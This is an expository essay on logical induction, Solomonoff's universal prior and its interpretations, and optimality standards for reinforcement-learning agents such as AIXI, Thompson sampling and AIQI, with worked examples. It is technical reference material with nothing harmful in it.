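The algorithm finds approximate prices at which a single trader gains at most $2^−n on day n, and so at most $1 in total. To deal with all traders at once, it makes copies of each with different budgets and scales down their trades so that no copy can lose more than its budget. It then combines a growing number of copies into one large trader, with weights that keep the total losses limited. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, which is impossible because its gains never exceed $1.

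### What logical inductors learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their results by describing a trader that would get rich if the result were false. Suppose the price of a sentence kept moving below 0.4 and back above 0.6. A trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell when it was high, gaining at least $0.20 each time with never more than $0.40 at risk. The price of every sentence therefore converges. (The actual proof uses a continuous version of this trader.)

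Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent. The prices of theorems tend to 1, the prices of refutable sentences tend to 0, and the price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1. No program can compute these limits, because the theorems and the refutable sentences are computably inseparable. Each day the algorithm gives all but finitely many sentences a price of 0, so it is always wrong about infinitely many theorems.

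A logical inductor can become confident in statements before they are proved. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but its later outputs take longer and longer to compute, and the axioms don't prove that it always will. The inductor's credence on day n that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2 still tends to 1, even if computing that output takes until long after day n. The sum of its credences in the three possible values also tends to 1. But it never becomes certain of the general rule, because the axioms don't prove it. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should become certain of a generalisation as it sees all the instances, but no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

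The calibration result applies to any list of sentences that a fast program can write down and the axioms can decide. Suppose the price is close to 0.8 infinitely often. If the proportion of true sentences among those cases converges, its limit is about 0.8. If it doesn't converge, it still returns close to 0.8 infinitely often. In some cases one can't expect more than this. For example, suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is entirely true or entirely false depending on a very distant digit of π. A credence of 0.5 is reasonable, but the proportion of true sentences so far is at least 90 per cent at the end of a true block and at most 10 per cent at the end of a false one.

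The credence that a digit of π is a 7 tends to 0.1 as the digits become more remote, provided that no polynomial-time selection rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out claims that are true more or less often than that. This condition is close to Church's version of von Mises's requirement, with a limit on the gambler's computing time. If the digits meet it, as is conjectured, frequency determines the credence even though nothing about π is random.

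### The cost of the guarantees

These results describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor modified to set every price to 0 on day 23 is still a logical inductor. The same is true after any change to the prices on finitely many days, so the criterion guarantees nothing about the credences on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

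The traders are fast, but the market that has to withstand them is slow. To set each day's prices, the algorithm checks possible sets of prices one by one against every assignment of truth values to the traded sentences. Thirty sentences have over a billion assignments, and the number of sentences grows as more traders join. Limiting traders to n² steps, for example, would allow a faster market that learns fewer patterns. The algorithm also doesn't select which sentences to work on, so it can't concentrate on the few that matter for a decision.

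### Bayesian or frequentist

One participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* calls logical induction frequentist because it has many "experts" compete without requiring them to be rational. One of these experts, called traders, may only compare the price of a sentence with that of its double negation, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to every possible series of observations. The same participant mentions boundedly rational inductive agents, a later proposal that extends this kind of competition to an agent's choices. The other participant calls logical induction frequentist for the broader reason that frequentists take an algorithm that can run and study its guarantees. But Bayesian networks can run too, and few people would call them frequentist.

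The guarantees themselves support the label better, because they hold for every source of proofs and every fast trader, with no averaging over a prior. The theorems hold whatever weights the builder chooses for the traders, though the weights affect how quickly the market learns.

The prices are still credences, since they describe what a reasoner expects before it has finished a calculation. They come to behave like Bayesian credences in some ways. Today's price approaches the price the reasoner expects to set later, and prices conditional on a new axiom form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. But the reasoner doesn't update its prices each day by conditionalising. Demski sees "a kind of family resemblance in the math" but no Bayesian update in the strict sense. A logical inductor receives a new fact without information about who reported it or why, but Demski still expects it to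 learn the right response to the Monty Hall problem, because traders could profit if it didn't.

So logical induction's probabilities have a Bayesian meaning, but its method isn't Bayesian, and it meets a frequentist standard. A defender of coherence can still regard it as an approximation to an ideal reasoner who knows every theorem. Demski's post presents this reply in a dialogue and answers that it matters how one corrects an inconsistency. For example, someone whose rule for the frequency of primes doesn't match their list of primes shouldn't fix the mismatch by adding composite numbers to the list. The ideal alone doesn't determine how to make such corrections, because the program that waits for each proof ends up with the same credences in all theorems and refutable sentences as a logical inductor.

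## How to read the universal prior of Solomonoff induction

The universal prior is a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. These are the probability assignments that monotone machines can produce from random input, including machines that may stop writing. Ray Solomonoff proposed the prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous around 1970. Hutter builds AIXI on it and describes the result as a theory without adjustable parameters. It is less clear what the prior's probabilities refer to, because one can define it either by assigning weights to hypotheses or by feeding coin tosses to a machine.

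### Two constructions of the same priors

The first construction is a Bayesian mixture. A program lists the lower semicomputable semimeasures as ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, and each gets a positive weight w(i), with a total of at most 1. The prior is

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) · νᵢ(x).

The second construction feeds fair coin tosses to a universal monotone machine U, which can imitate every other monotone machine. U first reads a code that identifies one of these machines, then runs that machine on the remaining tosses. The code has to show where it ends. In the scheme that Lang describes in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, each code comes after its own length. The code 10110 has five bits, and 5 is 101 in binary, which has three digits. The complete code is therefore 111, a 0 to end the count, 101 and finally 10110. It has 12 bits, so a series of fair tosses begins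 with it with probability 2^−12, or 1/4,096. The output of U begins with x with probability

λ_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(i)) · νᵢ(x),

where ℓ(i) is the length of the complete code for the machine that produces νᵢ. This is also a mixture, with weights that come from the coin.

Conversely, for every mixture with computable weights, some universal machine produces exactly the same probabilities from fair tosses. Sterkenburg calls this a representation theorem and credits it to Wood, Sunehag and Hutter and to his own 2017 work. He also shows that one can replace the fair tosses with any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, such as independent tosses of the 0.7 coin, and still get the same class of priors.

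The theorem leaves at least three readings open:

- The agent believes that some program with a fixed input produces its observations, and is unsure which. All the probabilities are credences.
- The agent believes that some law of chance holds, and is unsure which. The weights are credences and the νᵢ are chances.
- A physical process fed random bits to a machine, and the world is the output. All the probabilities are chances.

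The two readings assign the same probability to any given string, so neither the formulas nor the observations can favour one reading over the other. The predictions don't determine the weights either. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 1/3 each to the 0.3 coin, the 0.7 coin and the hypothesis that someone picked one of the two with a fair toss. It makes the same predictions as an agent that gives 1/2 to each coin and never considers how the coin was picked.

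Sunehag and Hutter (2011) argue for the belief reading in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. They consider an agent that has to accept or reject bets on which program is producing a sequence. If it accepts a bet, it must reject the opposite one, unless it is indifferent. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable bets must be acceptable, and so must any bet that can't lose. From these axioms they derive a list of numbers pⱼ, one for each program, which function like credences: the agent accepts a bet with payoffs rⱼ whenever Σ pⱼrⱼ is positive. They then use a principle of indifference to set the initial values, treating each bit of a program as a fair coin toss, and derive conditionalisation from the requirement that the agent not change its plans without reason.

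The proof assumes that the payoffs shrink towards zero along the list of programs. If the payoffs only have to stay below some limit, the axioms also allow credences that are merely finitely additive, which de Finetti wanted to permit.

Lang starts from the third reading. He assumes that the history of the world is the output of a randomly chosen program, and derives the mixture from that. He regards this assumption as a useful model but doubts that it is literally true, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and because the universe may not be discrete or computed.

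### Hypotheses as ways the world may be

If one of the hypotheses is the true environment μ, the agent's predictions should approach those of μ. How quickly they do so depends on μ's weight, which Hutter bases on the length of μ's description.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short program can print it. But there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. For a measure μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that prints a position of μ on the list. The usual weight of μ is 2^−K(μ), so each extra bit of description halves the weight.

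Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that a computable measure μ generates the observations. It gives the bound

Σₜ E[(μ(b | x) − ξ(b | x))²] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2,

where x is the string observed before step t, b is the next bit, and E is an average taken with μ. Lang gives the steps of the proof. The expected squared difference at each step is at most the expected value of ln(μ(b | x)/ξ(b | x)). Over the first n steps, these logarithms add up to ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)), where x now stands for all n bits. Since ξ(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) · μ(x), the sum can never exceed K(μ) · ln 2.

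If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, the expected total is at most 69.3. Each error of more than 0.1 in the probability of a 1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is below 7,000, however long the sequence is. The bound does not limit when they occur.

This result requires an assumption about nature, namely that a computable process generates the data. The process must also never stop, because μ has to be a proper measure. The relevant complexity is that of the agent's observations, not only of the laws of physics. As Lang points out, a hypothesis has to describe both the universe and the place and time within it from which the agent observes.

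### Hypotheses as rival predictors

One can also treat each νᵢ as a method of prediction, without supposing that any is true. The aim is then to predict nearly as well as the best method on the list, whatever sequence appears.

On the logarithmic score, a predictor loses −log₂ p bits when it gave probability p to the bit that occurred. The product of ν's successive probabilities along a string x is ν(x), so its total loss is −log₂ ν(x), and the regret of ξ relative to ν is

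log₂(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(ν(x)/(w(ν) · ν(x))) = −log₂ w(ν).

The inequality holds because ξ(x) is at least w(ν) · ν(x). If w(ν) = 1/1,024, the regret is at most 10 bits.

For example, suppose that ν is the measure of the 0.7 coin, and a sequence of 1,000 bits contains 700 heads. The 0.7 coin loses about 881 bits on this sequence, so ξ loses at most 10 bits more, or about 891. Predicting each bit with a probability of one half would lose 1,000. The bound holds whether the sequence came from a coin or from a person who wrote down whatever they liked, because it doesn't involve μ or an average. Over a million predictions, a regret of 10 bits comes to 0.00001 bits per prediction.

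The bound therefore still applies when nature isn't computable. Suppose an instrument prints the binary digits of Chaitin's halting probability, which no program can calculate. The universal prior can't learn these digits, but it loses at most a constant number of bits more than a fair-coin predictor, which no computable method can beat by more than a constant. If a second instrument repeats each digit, one method on the list predicts the first instrument with a fair coin and copies its digits to predict the second. The universal prior soon learns to do the same.

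This reading instead requires the assumption that every method a reasoner could follow is on the list. This is plausible if a method must be a mechanical procedure, since the Church–Turing thesis holds that Turing machines can carry out all such procedures. The weights then don't have to be credences or chances. Someone who gives a method a weight of 1/1,024 accepts a possible loss of 10 bits relative to it, without needing an opinion on whether the method is true.

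Unlike the convergence theorem, the regret bound also doesn't guarantee that predictions converge. It limits only a running total, so ξ can gain 5 bits on a rival, lose them again and repeat this forever, without its predictions ever settling close to the rival's. Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Sterkenburg also questions the list of possible prediction methods. If the possible methods are the computable predictors, a simple mixture of all computable measures has the same kind of regret bound, and its predictions always add up to 1. Solomonoff considered this mixture in 1964 and noted that it wasn't computable. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains its own mixture, but this advantage doesn't extend to predictions. Sterkenburg concludes that this class is hardly a natural description of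 the methods people could use.

### The missing probability

Since the universal prior is a semimeasure, its probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1. For example, it may give 0 a probability of 0.5 and 1 a probability of 0.25. One can treat the missing 0.25 as the probability that no further bit comes, or as ignorance, so that the probability of a 0 lies anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. One can also divide both numbers by their sum, as Solomonoff suggested, which gives 2/3 and 1/3.

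The choice of interpretation matters when an agent acts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defend the first. An agent needs a new percept before it can act again, so the interaction ends if the environment returns nothing, which they call the agent's death. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves as if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever, even though its design doesn't specify that reward.

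In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to regard a semimeasure as the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. They value a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, a calculation known as a Choquet integral.

They give the example of an agent that can choose between two actions in each cycle. The safe action always earns 1. The risky action earns 2, but half the time the environment returns nothing and the interaction ends. The reward in cycle t counts with a factor of 2^−t. An agent that always plays safe gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. An agent that always takes the risk receives its reward in cycle t with probability 2^−t, so on the death interpretation the value is

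2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3.

On the ignorance interpretation, the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the agent gets at least 1 in every cycle, even after the environment has stopped responding. This adds Σ 2^−t · (1 − 2^−t) = 2/3, for a total of 4/3. The risky policy is now better than the safe one.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards shows another difference.

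| Policy and interpretation | Rewards of 1 and 2 | Rewards of −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | −2 |
| Always risky, missing probability as death | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Always risky, missing probability as ignorance | 4/3 | −5/3 |

With proper probabilities, subtracting the same number from every reward can't change which policy is best. Subtracting 3 also lowers the worst-case values by 3. On the death interpretation, however, the agent switches from the safe policy to the risky one, because death still counts as 0 and every other outcome is now negative. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative.

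The worst-case calculation is also odd, because it can depend on a reward that the environment never gives. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards lowers the value of the risky policy from 4/3 to 2/3, since the worst continuation then yields nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations always agree when 0 is a possible reward and none are negative. They grant that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, but they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's actual chance of dying.

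An agent's experience couldn't correct a mismatch in any case. Suppose it gives equal credence to an environment with a 10 per cent risk of death in each cycle and to an otherwise identical safe one. After it survives ten cycles, its credence in the risky environment is only about 0.26, even if it is in that environment. Only the agent's death would be evidence of the risk, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that uses the universal prior comes to expect survival on the course it follows. It may still think that an action it has never tried would kill it.

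Sterkenburg doubts that the missing probability needs such an interpretation. In his view, theorists introduced semimeasures mainly because they wanted a class that contains its own mixture. If binary sequences can represent everything an agent might observe, he asks, why not the end of the world too? For example, the sequence could continue with 0s forever after the world ends. He also finds it unclear what it would mean for predictions to converge on a process that may stop.

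But adding 0s can't repair every hypothesis. For example, one machine picks a program at random and writes 1s if that program eventually stops. It can't be changed to write 0s otherwise, because no machine can detect in general that a program will never stop. Some of the missing probability therefore belongs to computations that run forever without output. This supports Sterkenburg's view that the gap comes from the method of construction, and counts against treating all of it as a forecast of death.

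### Dependence on the machine

Every universal machine has its own universal prior, which makes it harder to call any one prior objective. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the general difficulty with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If a code first separates vegetables from fruit and then apples from oranges, treating both values of each bit as equally likely gives the carrot a probability of 1/2. If each object has its own symbol and the symbols are treated as equally likely, the carrot's probability is 1/3.

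The usual reply is that any two universal machines can imitate each other. If U needs a code of c bits to imitate another machine V, then λ_U(x) is at least 2^−c · λ_V(x) for every string x, so the log loss of λ_U exceeds that of λ_V by at most c bits. A string's complexity also differs between the two machines by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string.

But even a small constant allows very different predictions. Suppose U is a machine that everyone considers natural, and that it gives ten 0s in a row a probability of 0.01. A second machine, U*, prints ten 0s followed by 1s forever if the first bit of its input is 0. If the first bit is 1, it runs U on the rest of the input. U* is universal, and because it needs only one extra bit to imitate U, its prior's total log loss is never more than 1 bit above that of U's prior. Yet after ten 0s, it gives a 1 a probability of at least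 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99. If another 0 appears instead, its log loss on that bit exceeds U's by at most the amount it saved on the first ten bits, plus 1 bit.

On the belief reading, choosing a machine is the familiar problem of choosing a prior. A subjective Bayesian can accept that people will choose different machines, but someone who claims that the prior is objective needs a further reason to prefer one. On the literal sampling reading, there would be a fact about which machine produced the world. Observations couldn't reveal it, because by the representation theorem, fair tosses with one machine can give the same prior as biased tosses with another.

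Defenders also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. With fair tosses, a short code gets more weight than a long one. With biased tosses, length alone no longer determines the weight. If a 1 has a probability of 0.7, a code of ten 1s has a weight of about 0.028, while a code of ten 0s has about 0.000006. Sterkenburg argues that the convergence theorem doesn't need the razor, because the proof uses only the fact that every hypothesis has some positive weight. However, the size of the bound depends on the weights. Someone who expects simple laws therefore has a reason to give them short codes, but this expectation is an assumption about the world that the theorem doesn't support.

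Lang's version of the prior weights each hypothesis by the total probability of all its codes, not just the shortest, so 1,024 codes of 20 bits count as much as one code of 10 bits. This removes the need for a second machine to define K, but it makes the weights depend even more on the machine that remains. If that machine accepts a code only when it appears twice in a row, the weight of a hypothesis with a single 10-bit code falls from 1/1,024 to about one in a million. The reduction factor grows without limit as codes get longer, whereas the usual weights of 2^−K(ν) change by at most a constant factor between machines. Lang concedes that the usual weights are probably the better basis for further theory.

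### Neth's dilemma

Two common objections to the universal prior are that it depends on the choice of machine and that it isn't computable. Its defenders reply to the first that all universal priors converge as the data accumulate, and to the second that one can approximate the prior. As Sterkenburg explains, Neth argued in 2023 that they can't give both replies, because computable approximations don't have to converge.

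If an approximation is a computable measure, Putnam's argument shows that there is a computable sequence it never learns, though another approximation may learn it. For example, Laplace's rule never learns 101010..., but a mixture of Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that the sequence is 101010... does. Both are computable, and their predictions move further apart with more data. Even these extreme cases can count as approximations, because for any computable predictor one can design a universal machine on which a search with a suitable time limit finds only that predictor.

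A defender could require all acceptable approximations to give zero probability to the same events. The approximations would then agree in the long run, but they would all exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. A defender could instead say that the agent's real credences are those of the uncomputable prior, and that the approximations only help to report them. This answers the dilemma if an agent can have such credences. But if a machine's credences are whatever its possible calculations and choices express, they are computable, and it is hard to see what would make the uncomputable prior its real one.

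### The prior as a gold standard

Solomonoff suggested that his prior could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg finds this empty as a description of progress in machine learning, because any method counts as an approximation to the universal prior on some machine. He also finds it too weak as advice, because it doesn't tell researchers which universal prior to approximate or which approximations work well on limited data, and every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the prior attractive. He thinks little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

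The first criticism depends on choosing the machine after seeing the method. If researchers name an ordinary programming language and a time limit in advance, they can measure how close a method comes to the resulting mixture. The regret bound also applies to this mixture and gives a useful finite guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the programs in the mixture, and the choice of language determines their weights, which supports Sterkenburg's second point. Lang suggests that approximating the universal prior may become more useful over long histories, while people with little data should rely more on their evolved expectations, which may suit the actual universe better.

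Grau-Moya and co-authors also used the sampling construction literally in 2024, when they trained neural networks to predict the outputs of randomly sampled programs. They described Solomonoff induction as having "arguably solved the century-old induction problem", and limited computing time to obtain a version that could run. In this training, the prior's probabilities are chances, because a computer draws the programs at random. If 80 per cent of the sampled outputs that begin with 0101 continue with a 0, a network does best on the logarithmic score by giving a 0 a probability of 0.8 at that point. But the weather and the stock market were not drawn from this sampler, so someone who uses the trained network to predict them is treating the sampling frequencies as prior credences, and has to defend the choice of machine and time limit as they would any other prior.

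Mingard and colleagues (2025) later looked for a similar preference for simplicity in networks that had not been trained on such data. They chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed from strings of bits to a single bit. The probability of a function was roughly 2^−K̃, where K̃ is an estimate of its complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression. A function whose estimate is 10 bits higher should therefore appear about a thousand times less often. They suggested that this bias helps explain why trained networks do well on new data, and noted a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction.

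Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but doubts that the comparison adds anything. Lempel–Ziv compression detects some regularities but misses others, such as those in the digits of π, even though a short program can print them. A network's bias of this kind therefore amounts to a particular assumption about its data, and he thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data fit that assumption.

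## Which guarantee to demand of an agent

A predictor that uses the universal prior loses at most a constant number of bits compared with any predictor in its class. There is no equally strong result for agents. An agent's actions partly determine what it observes, and it never sees the results of actions it didn't take. It can therefore predict its observations perfectly and still miss most of the available reward.

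One can judge such an agent by its average performance across environments, weighted by its own prior, or by its performance in each environment separately. AIXI is the standard example of an agent that does best on this average.

### AIXI and Bayes-optimality

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a formula for AIXI's choices. After a history h, it takes the action

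aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ ... max Σ (γₜrₜ + ... + γₘrₘ) · ξ(eₜ...eₘ | h, aₜ...aₘ).

Each maximum is over the actions at one step, and each sum is over the percepts that could follow. The reward in percept eₖ is rₖ, and the factor γₖ gives later rewards less weight. AIXI calculates backwards from step m. For every history that could lead up to that step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It assumes it will take that action, then does the same for step m − 1, and so on back to the present. The full definition lets m grow without limit.

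Let V(π, ν) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π in an environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Since ξ is a weighted average of environments,

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher V(π, ξ), so AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed V(π, ξ), with weights from the universal prior, as a measure of a policy's intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* still presents AIXI's optimality as the basis of this measure.

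Bayes-optimality is a natural requirement on the belief reading, because an agent with credences w can't expect any other policy to do better. On the sampling reading, it guarantees the best average result over many environments drawn from w, but guarantees little about the result in any one of them.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and the agent learns nothing from it. The risky action can't be undone, and it gives a reward of 1 per step forever in environment A and 0 per step forever in environment B.

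If the agent's credence in B is q, the risky action has an expected reward of 1 − q per step. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore takes the risk if q is below 0.4. If q is 0.5, it plays safe, learns nothing, and so plays safe forever. If A is the true environment, it then earns 0.4 less per step than it would by taking the risk.

Over the first T steps, an agent's regret in an environment is the expected total reward of the best policy for that environment minus that of the agent's own policy. A common demand is that regret grow more slowly than T in every environment of a class, so that the average regret per step tends to zero.

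No policy can meet this demand in both A and B. Let p be the probability that the agent has taken the risk by a given step. This probability is the same in both environments, because the agent's observations don't differ until it takes the risk. Its expected regret at that step is 0.4 · (1 − p) in A and 0.6 · p in B. The first is zero only if p is 1, and the second only if p is 0. Also,

0.6 · [0.4 · (1 − p)] + 0.4 · [0.6 · p] = 0.24,

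so a weighted average of the two regrets is always 0.24, and at least one of them must be 0.24 or more.

To minimise its worst-case regret, the agent can take the risk at the first step with probability 0.4 and otherwise never take it. Its expected regret is then 0.24 per step in either environment. If it knows it will act for exactly 1,000 steps, it can also do this without randomising, by playing safe for 600 steps and then taking the risk. It loses 0.4 on each of 600 steps in A, or 0.6 on each of 400 steps in B, a total of 240 in either case.

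| Policy | Regret per step in A | Regret per step in B | Average reward per step if A and B have equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the risk | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Take the risk at once | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Take the risk at once with probability 0.4, otherwise never | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The policy in the last row is also Bayes-optimal for an agent with a credence of exactly 0.4 in B, since both actions then have an expected reward of 0.6. The two standards can therefore recommend the same behaviour, but someone who minimises worst-case regret derives the figure of 0.4 without holding it as a credence in B.

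*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) discusses another per-environment guarantee. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the difference between its value and the best value still attainable tends to zero. The comparison starts from the agent's present history, so it ignores opportunities the agent has already lost.

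In the example, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually take the risk, however confident it is of B, because otherwise it would fall short by 0.4 forever in A. In B it then earns nothing and its regret grows by 0.6 per step, but it still counts as optimal because no policy could now do better. Leike and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, noting that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure.

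Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality either. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent picks the worse one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret after 1,000 steps is only 10. But each time it picks the worse option, its value falls short of the best value by a fixed amount, so the difference doesn't converge to zero.

Hutter had already shown that every agent, including AIXI, fails in some environments to approach the performance of an agent that knows the environment. In his best-known example, one of two actions leads to maximum reward forever and the other to minimum reward forever, with no indication of which is which.

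### Priors that prevent exploration

Bayes-optimal agents can fail to explore even where there are no traps. Suppose the agent in the example can return to the safe action at any time. Trying the risky action once reveals which environment it is in and loses at most 0.6. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, it gains 0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...) = 40 from finding out that A is true. But a Bayes-optimal agent never tries the action if its credence in B is above 40/40.6, or about 0.985, so if A is true, it loses 0.4 per step forever.

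Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a universal prior can have this effect on AIXI for almost any behaviour. They take any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. They give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent's credences in ν and ξ are about 0.909 and 0.091.

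These credences don't change while the agent follows π, because both parts then predict the same percepts. The agent expects a reward of at most 0.091 from any departure, since only the smaller part allows any reward after one. It therefore follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.1. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

The new mixture still gives every environment in the class a positive weight. As a predictor, it is almost as good as ξ, because its log loss is never more than log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, greater. For an agent that acts, however, the same change can be disastrous. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random. (If it cared only about the next reward, the threat of later punishment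 would have no effect, and it would learn to predict.)

For agents that care only about their first m steps, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes all actions equally good. Their universal machine combines each of the first m actions with a random bit before the environment receives it. Under the agent's credences, its observations are then independent of its actions, so every policy is Bayes-optimal.

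These constructions show that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the prior. AIXI with one universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another, and any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* correctly says that AIXI automatically, or at least implicitly, balances exploration against using what it already knows, but the prior determines how much it explores.

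Another standard, Pareto optimality, doesn't use a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it when the class of environments contains all computable ones. For any two policies that choose differently after some history, there is a computable environment that leads to that history, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other.

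Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind their bad priors unnatural, so their results don't show that AIXI would misbehave with an ordinary programming language. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. One could require that a natural machine and a reference machine be able to imitate each other with short programs, but that requires choosing the reference machine.

A subjective Bayesian can also reply that an agent with a dogmatic prior is acting sensibly, since it expects disaster if it departs from π. Someone who replies this way defends the agent's rationality but gives up the idea that Bayes-optimality makes AIXI an objective standard for other agents.

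AIXI does learn to predict the value of its own policy, but not the value of policies it never tries. Leike and Hutter also mention that Bayes-optimal agents, whatever their prior, are asymptotically optimal in the class of ergodic Markov decision processes if they look further and further ahead as time passes. In these processes, each percept depends only on the previous percept and action, and the agent can always get back to any state.

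### Thompson sampling

AIXI does not come to act optimally in every computable environment, though Meulemans and colleagues recall that researchers had conjectured it would. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment from its current credences and acts as if it were the true one. The agent keeps to each draw for one effective horizon, which is enough steps to cover nearly all the weight its discounting gives to the future, and then draws again.

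With a credence of 0.5 in B, the agent in the original example takes the risk at the first draw with probability 0.5. If it draws B, it plays safe for one horizon, learns nothing and draws again. The probability that it has taken the risk within ten draws is 1,023/1,024. In the version where it can go back, even an agent with a credence of 0.99 in B eventually tries the risky action, on average at the hundredth draw.

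Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected shortfall in value tends to zero. The true environment must belong to a known countable class, and the prior must give it positive weight. Any positive weight is enough, so a dogmatic prior can delay exploration but not prevent it.

They also assume recoverability in order to bound regret. Recoverability concerns two agents that both follow the best policy from now on, one of which has followed the best policy from the start and the other the worst policy until now. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected values tends to zero as time passes. Environment B is recoverable if the agent can return to the safe action. If it can't, the environment isn't recoverable, because one agent still gets 0.6 per step and the other gets 0.

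In recoverable environments, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps. This result assumes that the discount factors stay positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon also grows more slowly than the number of steps. If each step reduces the weight of rewards by the same factor, the horizon doesn't grow, and recoverability becomes a very strong assumption because recovery from past mistakes has to get faster over time.

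These theorems don't give a rate of learning, but definite rates are possible for narrower classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites a bound for ergodic Markov decision processes with S states and N actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other in at most d steps on average. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over T steps is at most proportional to dS√(NT).

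Thompson sampling can also explore too much. Leike and colleagues consider n slot-machine problems, each with n + 1 levers. In every problem, the first lever pays 1 − ε, one other lever pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 100 and ε = 0.005, an agent that always pulls the first lever loses 0.5 in total over 100 steps. This policy is Bayes-optimal if the agent weights all the problems equally and discounts by 0.99 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50. The agent that stays with the first lever takes 10,000 steps to lose as much, but its losses keep growing.

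Convergence in mean allows large mistakes if their probability tends to zero. Strong asymptotic optimality is stricter and requires the shortfall to tend to zero with probability 1. Thompson sampling doesn't achieve this in general, and no deterministic policy can.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) comes close with an agent called AIQI, which has no model of its environment. AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to estimate the reward that would follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small fixed probability it chooses at random. For any ε above zero, AIQI can be set up so that its shortfall eventually stays within ε with probability 1. AIXI, like any other deterministic agent, can't do this for ε below 1/4.

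AIQI also needs one of its predictors to be right about the rewards that AIQI itself will receive. This is harder to meet than it sounds, because those rewards depend on how AIQI acts, which depends on the predictors. Reflective oracles provide a class of predictors that meets this condition. Random exploration doesn't solve the problem of traps either. If AIQI explores on 1 per cent of steps in the original example, half of these choices are risky, so the probability that it takes the risk within 1,000 steps is more than 99 per cent.

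### Optimistic agents

*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) instead describes an agent that considers a finite set of environments, finds the one in which some policy would earn the most, and follows that policy. In the safe and risky example, it takes the risk at once, because environment A offers 1 per step.

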